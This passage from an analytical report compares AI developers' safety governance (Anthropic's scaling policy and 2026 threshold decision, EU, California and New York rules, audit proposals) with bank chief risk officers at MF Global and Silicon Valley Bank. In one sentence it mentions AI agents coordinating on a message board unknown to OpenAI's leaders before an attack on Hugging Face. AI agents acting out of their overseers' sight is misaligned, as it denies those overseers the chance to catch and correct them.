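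- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections and delay until it does.
- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is comparable, but will not necessarily delay.

In practice, this moves the burden of proof. Under the old promise, doubt about whether safeguards were adequate was a reason to stop, whereas under the new commitments, doubt about the competition releases Anthropic from the duty to stop. Such doubt will be common, because AI companies do not show one another their unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It has no duty to delay in a fourth scenario, the one it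 considers likely, in which several developers are equally advanced and at least one is careless.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. That is true, and fairer to the company than calling the new policy a licence to proceed. But a freedom to pause leaves the RSO in a weaker position than a duty did, because the officer can no longer point to a written promise and has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise.

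### November 2026: a threshold met by forecast

The rewritten threshold for automated research soon led to an ambiguous case. It counts as crossed if, among other conditions, Anthropic will "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency that normally grows 9-fold in a year would grow 81-fold.

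The company reworded the threshold in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it also clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would multiply the measure by about 76 instead of 81, a difference too small to measure reliably.

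In any case, the number alone could not show that the threshold had been crossed, because it must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors explained the speed-up in 2025, although it thought its AI models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

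On November 10, nine days before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had assessed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not meeting the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

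Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof. Benchmark results appear after the research that produced them, and Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing does not identify the future models or give the amount of acceleration the company expects from them, and METR could not discuss the forecasts it saw.

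It is also unclear what the determination requires Anthropic to do. The mandatory outside review and the promise to delay when in the lead apply to a "highly capable" *model*, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If the threshold is met only because of models that Anthropic expects to build, there may be no such model yet. The policy assigns that question of interpretation to the RSO.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). In an essay, Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary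 first steps towards legislation he was proposing, and rejected a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause alone, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for a law or an agreement with its rivals. Its critics had been asking for more. The day before the share sale, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement led by Hiscott and Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, about the risks the company was taking. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes delay for the sake of safety under the current policy. It is weaker evidence about the joint approval procedure, because a chief executive who already wants to wait does not need an RSO to stop him.

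Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on news of the delay. Investors may have valued the caution, or they may have been reacting to something else that day. The delay was also only several weeks, to a model that did not yet exist. A company gives up much less that way than by holding back a finished model while a rival sells its own.

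## Chief risk officers in banks

The strength of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer depends partly on how easily the chief executive could appoint someone more agreeable. Banks have long had the same problem with the chief risk officer (CRO), a senior executive who measures and limits a company's risks but does not run the businesses that take them. The broker MF Global failed in 2011, nine months after its chief executive replaced a CRO who had raised doubts. Investigators published the dates, sums and arguments in much more detail than any AI developer has given about its own decisions.

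### What a CRO does

A financial firm's board usually approves a "risk appetite", a statement of how much risk the firm will accept. The CRO's staff turn it into limits, such as the largest amount of one country's bonds that traders may hold. They compare the firm's positions with the limits, often daily, and report any breach to someone more senior. They also run stress tests, which estimate how much money the firm would lose, or how much cash it would need, if several things went wrong at once.

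In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires large banks to have a chief risk officer (CRO). The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014), now covers banking groups with average assets of $100 billion or more. Their CROs must report directly to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has the same requirement for groups with average assets of $50 billion to $100 billion.

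Reporting to both the chief executive and the board lets a chief risk officer (CRO) work alongside the people taking the risks and still bring bad news to people who don't run the business. A CRO who reported only to the chief executive could be overruled without any director hearing about it, and one who reported only to the board might learn of a new business too late to influence it.

The risk committee must have no other function. Its chair must not have worked for the bank in the past three years or be an immediate family member of a recent executive. The committee must meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks.

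These provisions make it likely that directors will hear a CRO's doubts. They do not let the CRO veto a trade that the chief executive and the board both want, and they do not require the bank to get the risk committee's consent before dismissing the CRO.

### MF Global's bet on European governments

MF Global mainly arranged trades in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. It hired Michael Roseman as CRO in August 2008, after one of its traders lost $141 million overnight on unauthorised bets on wheat. Two consulting firms that reviewed the loss had recommended creating the post. Roseman (2012) writes in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* that he reported to the chief executive, sat on the executive management team and regularly briefed the board.

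Jon Corzine, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, became chairman and chief executive of MF Global in March 2010. The firm was losing money, and Corzine planned to turn it into an investment bank. Part of the plan was to earn profits by trading with the firm's own money.

That summer, bonds issued by several indebted European governments were cheap because investors feared a default. Corzine thought the fear was excessive. European countries had just created a bailout fund that would last until June 2013, and MF Global could buy bonds that matured before then.

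MF Global financed the purchases with "repo-to-maturity" trades, in which it used each bond as collateral for a loan that lasted until the bond matured. The bond paid more interest than the loan cost, and accounting rules let the firm record the difference as profit immediately and take the bond off its balance sheet. But the firm still bore the loss if a government defaulted.

The trades also exposed MF Global to demands for more cash. Its lender required a cash deposit, called margin, and could increase it if the bonds' price fell or if the lender began to doubt MF Global's credit. The margin on the first trades was as low as 3%. On $4 billion of bonds, an increase from 3% to 15% would require another $480 million, even if every government eventually paid its debts.

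### Roseman's objections

The House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) and Roseman's statement together show how the limit on these bonds rose:

| Date | Limit | Who approved it | The CRO's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | $1 billion | Corzine and Roseman | Roseman agreed, with cautions |
| September 2010 | $4 billion | Board | Roseman was increasingly concerned |
| November 2010 | $4.75 billion | Board | Roseman warned of a cash shortage |
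| March 2011 | $5.8 billion, temporarily | Board | The new CRO, Michael Stockman, supported it |
| June 2011 | $8.5 billion | Board | Stockman supported it if the firm had enough cash |

Roseman initially accepted the trade. He and Corzine disagreed in the summer about how likely a default was, but they settled on a $1 billion limit, and Roseman thought the firm could easily finance or sell that amount. They later raised the limit together. At about $2 billion, Roseman decided the position had exceeded the risk appetite the board had approved, and he told Corzine they needed to consult the directors.

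Taking the decision to the board also changed Roseman's role. He and Corzine had approved limits below $2 billion together, but for higher limits he advised a board that Corzine chaired. In November, management asked Roseman to present its request for a higher limit, although he had stronger doubts about it than any other executive.

He brought a detailed stress test to that meeting. It estimated the cash MF Global would need if bond prices fell and lenders demanded larger deposits, first for one country and then for all the countries and lenders together. Some directors called the combined scenario implausible. The board approved the increase on condition that it revisit the limits in early 2011.

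The disagreement was largely about whether different countries would get into trouble at the same time. If, for example, four countries each had a 10% chance of a crisis in a given year and the crises were independent, the chance of all four in the same year would be one in 10,000, which a director could reasonably ignore. If a crisis in one country always spread to the rest, the chance would be one in ten. Europe had little recent experience from which to estimate how likely a crisis was to spread, so neither side could prove its case. In the same month, however, the clearing house that handled the trades demanded a 15% deposit on some of MF Global's Irish bonds, which showed that at least part of Roseman's scenario was realistic.

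### The replacement of the risk officer

In November 2010, according to the House Financial Services Committee staff, Corzine told Roseman to report to the chief operating officer, Bradley Abelow, instead of the board. Abelow had worked with Corzine at Goldman Sachs and had been his chief of staff when Corzine was governor of New Jersey. In January 2011, Corzine dismissed Roseman and appointed Stockman.

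Corzine later said he needed a CRO who knew more about the kind of business MF Global was entering. Roseman, who had managed risk for a bank's trading and underwriting in the United States, rejected that explanation. He testified that his views on risk "certainly played a factor" in the decision to replace him, though he said he was not in a position to give the reason for it (House Financial Services Committee, *The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2*, 2012).

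The dates are consistent with both accounts. Corzine hired a search firm to find a new CRO in September 2010, so the stress test Roseman presented in November did not prompt the search. But by Roseman's account, their discussions about the risk also became much more serious that September.

Accounts also differ on how much authority the post lost. The committee's staff concluded that the new reporting line "effectively sidelined" Roseman and deprived the board of an independent assessment. The staff worked for the House's Republican majority, so they may have been inclined to judge Corzine, a former Democratic senator, harshly. Stockman testified that he had largely the same responsibilities as Roseman and could still speak to the board. He did present the risks to the board in detail.

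The change still mattered because, although Stockman could reach the directors, he answered every day to a close associate of the man whose trades he was checking.

In February 2011 one director, Martin Glynn, warned Stockman that he would "be under tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits outside the firm's main business, to make up for weak earnings elsewhere. The following month, Stockman supported an increase to $5.8 billion. He told the board that it could lead to cash demands of $297 million to $761 million, but that investors thought a default was unlikely.

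### Stockman's change of mind

Stockman became worried as European markets worsened. In July 2011 he recommended that MF Global reduce its exposure with hedges, trades that would gain value if the bonds lost value. On July 30 he wrote to Corzine that he did not support any further increase. Roseman had begun raising similar concerns about cash about ten months earlier, when the position was less than a third as large. Stockman testified that he had not been aware of specific concerns when he joined, although the board minutes he read highlighted the risks.

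Stockman attributed his change of view to the market, and he may have been right to find the trade acceptable in March. A CRO should adjust to new evidence. But by August MF Global held about $7.4 billion of the bonds after hedges, four and a half times its shareholders' equity, so reducing the exposure had become much more expensive.

The directors were under pressure too. In June, when they asked to meet without management, Corzine said outside the meeting that if they did not think he was the "right guy", they should perhaps find someone else. Stockman's timeline, which relies on a colleague's account, records a similar remark to the directors in August. The board then had to weigh a risk it could not measure against the immediate harm of losing a famous chief executive while the company was weak.

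At the August meeting, Stockman presented a new estimate of the possible cash demands, ranging from $246 million to $930 million. The board and Corzine thought hedging would cost too much. They decided to buy no more bonds and let the holdings shrink as the existing ones matured. They also ordered a contingency plan, which staff called "break the glass".

The finance and treasury departments led work on that plan because the CRO had no formal responsibility for the firm's supply of cash. A senior member of Stockman's team helped, but Stockman testified that he did not see the final version while he worked at the firm. The plan, dated October 13, estimated that MF Global could survive for a month under severe stress.

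### Why the firm failed

MF Global filed for bankruptcy 18 days later, on October 31. It had reported a quarterly loss of $119 million the previous week, and investors had learned how large its European holdings were. Rating agencies had cut its credit rating to junk, and customers, lenders and trading partners all wanted their money back at once.

The bonds themselves did not default. Stockman testified in February 2012 that every matured bond in the portfolio had paid in full. Corzine was therefore right, at least up to that point, about the risk he and Roseman had first argued over. But the collapse closely resembled the scenario in Roseman's second warning, a sudden need for cash, which had been confidently judged implausible.

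Much of the harm fell on customers, who had no say in the trade. In the final days, staff searching for cash drew on accounts that held both customers' money and the firm's, without accurate records of which was which. Customers' accounts were $1.6 billion short, and the firm had about 36,000 futures customers, including farm cooperatives. Without the rush for cash, staff would have had much less reason to touch the accounts, though better advice on European bonds would not have fixed the records.

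Louis Freeh, the trustee for the bankrupt parent company, concluded that Corzine and his managers had ignored the CRO's advice on trading strategy, according to CBS News' *MF Global trustee*. Roseman's account differs slightly. He told Congress that the risks had been transparent, and blamed resistance to certain stress scenarios and weak control over how much the firm put into one kind of investment. The directors heard his warning, debated it and chose to proceed.

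Regulation YY might not have saved MF Global, even if it had existed in 2011 and applied to brokers. In 2010 Roseman already reported to the chief executive and could address the board. The rule's greatest benefit would probably have been a risk committee with an outside chair, because Corzine presided over the board that set his own trading limits. The rule would also have required the committee to oversee cash management, with an independent review of that management at least once a year.

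### Silicon Valley Bank: a vacant post

A bank can also weaken its risk function by leaving the post of chief risk officer (CRO) empty. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money after the bank lost heavily on long-term bonds. According to investingLive's *SVB did not have a chief risk officer from April to December* (2023), the bank disclosed that its CRO, Laura Izurieta, stopped performing the role in April 2022 and left in October. Her successor, Kim Olson, took over in December.

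Interest rates rose quickly in those eight months, which reduced the value of the bonds. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*, an article on the Federal Reserve's review, reported that in April 2022 the bank hired a consultant to produce a report concluding that its deposits were safer than before. A CRO might have challenged that conclusion, or at least asked why the bank wanted it at that time.

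The vacancy cannot explain the whole failure. The bank had a CRO when it bought most of the bonds, so having one did not prevent the original mistake. A CRO in 2022 could only have pressed the bank to hedge or sell bonds that had already lost value, and other executives could have refused.

Regulation YY required the bank to appoint a CRO, but it sets no deadline for filling a vacancy and no default rule for the period when the post is empty. Under the present rule, a vacancy costs the bank less than a CRO who objects. A stricter rule could freeze increases in risk limits until the post is filled, so the bank would lose money by leaving it empty.

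### Studies of bank risk functions

Two failures cannot show whether strong risk officers usually help. Economists have tried to find out by comparing how banks fared in the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli published the best-known study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, in 2013. They scored roughly 70 of the largest listed American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk functions. A bank scored higher for having a CRO, making the CRO an executive officer, paying the CRO well compared with the chief executive, and having an experienced and active risk committee.

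Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

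Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had no significant relationship with performance, and some had a negative one.

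These results support having the chief risk officer report directly to the board, but they do not measure harm to outsiders. A bank's shareholders can profit from a risk whose losses would fall mainly on depositors or taxpayers. Tail risk is closer to what a safety regulator would want to know, although it also measures losses to shareholders.

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers (CROs) went on to hold more of the new and risky derivatives that spread before the 2008 financial crisis. They suggested that many CROs saw their job as raising returns for a given amount of risk, which made complex derivatives attractive. They also argued that traders became less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk.

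The studies can be reconciled, because Pernell and colleagues looked at what happened after banks appointed a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measured the officer's standing and the quality of the committee. A bank could appoint a CRO with little authority, take more risk because it felt protected, and fare worse than a bank with no CRO.

### Do strong risk officers make banks cautious?

A cautious bank may appoint a powerful CRO because it already wants to avoid risk. Banks with powerful CROs would then fail less often even if the CROs had no effect. Suppose that CROs have no effect and that 50 of 100 banks are cautious and 50 are bold. In a crisis, 5% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones fail. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have powerful CROs, the failure rate is 8% among banks with powerful CROs and 17% among the others. The difference arises only because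 more of the banks with powerful CROs are cautious.

MF Global shows how such a pattern can arise. Corzine wanted a larger position, and the firm then had a less independent CRO. A researcher who saw only the weaker reporting line and the bankruptcy might conclude that the reporting line caused the bankruptcy, when Corzine's appetite for risk contributed to both.

A simple comparison of banks can also understate how useful risk functions are, if many banks strengthen them only after a large loss. MF Global, for example, created Roseman's job because it had suffered one.

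Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for other differences between banks and compared each year's risk with the previous year's score. This makes it less likely that the link arose simply because good years let banks spend more on their risk functions. But a new chief executive could still have strengthened the risk function and cut risk for the same underlying reason. A convincing test would need a change in the authority of some CROs but not others, for reasons unrelated to how much risk their banks wanted.

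Strong risk functions probably help somewhat, though less than the statistics suggest. MF Global provides direct evidence that a CRO can slow a decision and force it into the open. Roseman made Corzine go to the board, and the board attached a condition to its approval, but the position still grew.

### What carries over to an AI developer

An AI developer could easily copy the rule that sent the MF Global decision to the board. Roseman and Corzine could act together while the position was small, but the firm needed the directors' consent before buying bonds beyond the approved risk appetite. A developer could let executives approve most releases but require a board vote whenever its senior safety officer considers it unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The officer could do without a veto because the decision would move to people with less to gain from a launch.

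That right would need protection from the response Corzine chose, and a developer could provide that protection without better tests of AI models. It could require its independent directors to approve any decision to dismiss the officer, change the officer's reporting line or leave the post empty. It could also pay the officer in cash instead of shares, so that a delayed release would not reduce the officer's wealth.

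Other parts of the banking system are harder to copy. Roseman could express his scenario in dollars, compare it with the cash MF Global had, and cite the daily market price of insurance against default. An AI developer has no comparable record of catastrophes caused by its models and no market price for the risk, so a sceptical director can dismiss a scenario even more easily than MF Global's directors did.

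Banks must also hold capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Regulation YY requires large banks to hold an amount in line with the Federal Reserve's capital and stress-test rules. More risk generally requires more capital, so a risky decision costs the bank some money even when its CRO loses the argument. In the earlier model, capital rules raise *h*, the share of the harm that the decider bears. An AI developer that releases a model over its safety staff's objections does not have to set aside money for the people it might harm.

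A bank can also reduce many risks gradually. MF Global's European position shrank from $7.4 billion in August to $6.3 billion in October as bonds matured, although that was too slow to save the firm. An AI developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back copies once the model has been stolen or published for download.

Banks also have supervisors who can examine their records and order changes. Supervisors may back a CRO whose warning the board rejects, but they face the same ambiguous evidence. In February 2011, shortly after MF Global dismissed Roseman, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York named the firm's American broker a primary dealer, one of the firms that trade directly with the New York Fed. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors saw problems but did not force the bank to fix them. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review of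 that failure, wanted a culture that "empowers supervisors to act in the face of uncertainty", according to Semafor.

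## Risk officers and internal audit at AI developers: what law asks and companies do

Regulation YY requires a large American bank to have a chief risk officer and specifies whom that officer reports to. The main rules for AI developers are less specific. The European Union's voluntary code describes a similar post. California requires large developers to publish their internal rules and follow them, and New York will do the same from January 2027. None of these texts specifies whose view prevails when a risk officer and a head of product read the same evidence differently.

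### The three lines model at an AI developer

The European code closely resembles the three lines model, which divides duties between those who take risks, those who monitor them, and internal auditors who check both. According to Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially popular in finance. At a company about to release a model with strong biology skills, it might work like this:

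- *First line.* The research and product teams build the model, run the first tests and install filters that block dangerous questions. They are responsible for the risk because they can change the model.
- *Second line.* A risk function under a CRO helps to design the tests, checks whether testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and challenges the claim that the filters are good enough.
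- *Third line.* Internal auditors check whether the filters are switched on, whether the risk function really challenged the product team, and whether its objections reached the people deciding. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Each line can catch mistakes that the others miss. For example, Anthropic's classifiers had an eleven-month gap that nobody noticed. An auditor who tested them every quarter could have found it months earlier. But under the three lines model, the second line can only monitor and challenge the first, and the CRO has no veto.

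### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy on a nonprofit's website, contains the part on severe risks from the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Signatories must allocate four kinds of responsibility:

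| Responsibility | Duty | Example of who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Head of Research or Head of Product |
| Support and monitoring | Help with that work, check it, and conduct risk assessments | Chief Risk Officer, or Vice President, Safety & Security Framework |
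| Assurance | Tell the board whether the company's processes are adequate | Chief Audit Executive or Head of Internal Audit |

Under the Code, a company that fills the posts this way is presumed to have met the requirement, but companies may divide the duties differently to suit their structure.

The most important condition is that the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk. Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). That combination would probably not meet the condition if the RSO's job is to monitor risk. If the job is to own the risk, Anthropic needs somebody else to monitor it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found Anthropic's policy unclear about which job the RSO has.

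The Code is weaker than the banking rule in that it does not give the monitoring executive direct access to the board. A CRO who reported only to the chief executive could fit the Code's description. The directors would then have to rely on the auditors for an independent account.

The company's leadership must also check that the people responsible for risk have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because thorough tests of a model may compete with training runs and customers for the same chips. The requirement also covers the committee that does the overseeing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears from outside to have no staff of its own, which would be hard to reconcile with this requirement unless the company lent it enough people.

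Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the signs of such a culture include staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. These are examples of good practice, not separate duties. The drafters considered existing legal protection for whistleblowers too limited and recommended that the EU's AI Office open its own reporting channel.

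Under the Code, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but the company chooses the size of the margin. On one biology test, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 against OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. Astra would still have been below the threshold if OpenAI had lowered it by a margin of 0.05, but above it if the margin had been 0.10.

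By the time a model goes on sale, the company must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed and describes how the company made it. If the report is candid, the regulator could learn that a chief executive had overruled a risk officer, but perhaps only when the model is released.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the "internal governance practices"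 that ensure staff carry out these processes. The law does not require a risk officer, a risk committee or an auditor.

SB 53 works mainly by making each company's own rules binding. If a framework gave the risk officer a veto, a chief executive who ignored it would expose the company to a penalty of up to $1 million. The maximum penalty is 1% of the $100 million cost of delay in the earlier example, so the fine alone would rarely change a decision. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague about who decides, because they can't be penalized for breaking a commitment they never made. A company can also change its rules first and publish the new version and its reasons up to 30 days later.

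SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

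If a case reaches court, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same even without the report.

This protection suits clear dangers better than ambiguous ones. An engineer who sees a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold may struggle to call that a "specific and substantial" danger, but can still report the company for skipping a step in its framework. The list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators, so these provisions would probably not cover communications with METR, which were central to Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI.

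New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording as California's on internal governance and reviews before release. The act allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists what legislators removed from the New York law in March 2026: a yearly outside audit, a requirement to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and specific protection for employees who report safety concerns. They also dropped a ban on releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban would have let a court examine the release decision itself as well as the paperwork, though it would not have determined who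 inside the company made that decision.

New York has put a new office in its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, in charge of the RAISE Act. According to Cooley, the office can write further rules, including on reporting, so the requirements could grow. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had set up a team to enforce the law.

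The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the Illinois law also takes effect in 2027, so California's is the only one of the three in force.

### Who prevails in a dispute

Suppose a CRO thinks a model's risk is unacceptable, the head of product disagrees, and the chief executive sides with the head of product. Under the Code, the company has then determined that the risk is acceptable, because the Code leaves that decision to the company rather than to any particular post. The release would also comply with SB 53 if the company's published framework lets the chief executive decide, and the RAISE Act will work the same way.

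Legislators had some reason to leave open whether risk officers should have a veto. Developers are structured very differently, and a law that gave every risk officer a veto could give it to people who don't understand the evidence or who lose nothing by waiting. American banking rules don't give the chief risk officer a veto either, but they do more to ensure that directors hear about a dispute.

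### What companies put in writing

Companies could settle the question in their own frameworks, but most have not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score for governance was 20%, with a range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Some of the results were:

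| Criterion | Best score | Scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for go/no-go decisions | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the 12 scored 50% or more |
| Clear risk owners | 75% (Microsoft) | Nine scored 25% or less |
| Management risk committee | 90% (G42) | The median was 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight scored 0% |
| People who can challenge management | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | Seven scored 10% or less |
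| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven, including OpenAI, scored 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less |

Nearly every company describes how it will make a decision, but few describe anyone who could effectively oppose it.

The grades measure companies' documents, not their conduct, and some are out of date. Anthropic, for example, has since replaced the policy that the graders scored. A company can also have internal auditors and still score zero for internal audit. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, but Amazon and Meta both scored zero because their frameworks do not commit their auditors to checking the risks of advanced AI.

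A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance and 39% for risk analysis. The graders suggest that developers could adopt good governance practices from other industries, whereas adequate methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, developers can improve their decision rights without waiting for better tests.

Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance. The version of its framework that the graders read referred to review by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Google may have capable review councils, but an outsider could not tell from that phrase who sat on them or whether they could stop a release or only advise on it.

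G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is much more specific. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a product. The board receives detailed test results at least every six months, and G42 also commits to yearly outside audits of its compliance. But G42 is not one of the leading developers, and the graders note that companies outside that group may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

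Amazon's framework sends any result above a critical threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president for the team that developed the model, who has a direct interest in the release. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is unusual in giving the final decision to its board or the risk management committee.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that internal auditors could inform directors about the company's risks independently of its executives. They could also identify safety practices that don't work and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI leaders handling the server failure did not know of the agents' message board or understand its significance. An auditor reviewing how warnings reached senior staff might have exposed that weakness beforehand.

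Studies in other industries link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. As with the studies of bank CROs, part of the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit. Model audits check whether a model's dangerous-capability evaluations are valid and its filters reliable. They provide the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive, can delay releases, and go out of date quickly as users find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as access controls and incident response. Governance audits cover safety committees, release approvals and the power to override objections. They are cheaper, cause less delay and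 stay valid for longer.

A governance audit could establish whether the CRO saw the full results, had time to read them and put an objection in writing, but not whether the objection was right. It might also reveal a pattern across disputes. Suppose the risk function and the product teams disagreed ten times in a year over ambiguous evidence, and the chief executive sided with the product teams every time. If each decision had been a coin toss, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. The directors could ask for an explanation without having to settle any of the ten disputes themselves.

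Schuett acknowledges three objections. The first is friction, since audits take time from the people who build and test models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company at that pace would release about three between yearly audits. Auditing each model would keep the findings current but add delay to every release.

Senior management can also make internal auditors less critical. Auditors are employees, and the chief executive may influence their budget and careers even if they formally report to the board. MF Global's chief executive weakened his chief risk officer by changing the reporting line, so an AI developer's directors would need to control the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal themselves.

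For ambiguous evidence, the most important objection to internal audit is that auditors must be able to recognise bad practice. An auditor trained in finance can confirm that a safety committee met and kept minutes, but may not notice that testers used weak methods, like those that made GPT-4 Turbo look much worse at hacking than it was. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can hire outside specialists, which would help if enough specialists were available.

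### Outside audits of how a company decides

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent organisations audit a developer as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. The auditors would read governance records and interview staff as well as examine models. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

1. A time-limited audit, mainly of one system, that relies heavily on information from the company. The best current assessments reach this level.
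2. A broader audit of the whole company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
3. A deeper audit that takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible.
4. Continuous checking that could rule out significant deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either.

Outside auditors may depend on the company for fees, though not on its chief executive for promotion. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways of paying auditors. Under their proposal, a company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. That would be a big change, because none of the 12 graded frameworks included a promise to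 let outside evaluators publish without interference, and Anthropic kept the right to veto one of METR's reviews. Some of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI companies, so their employers could gain from it.

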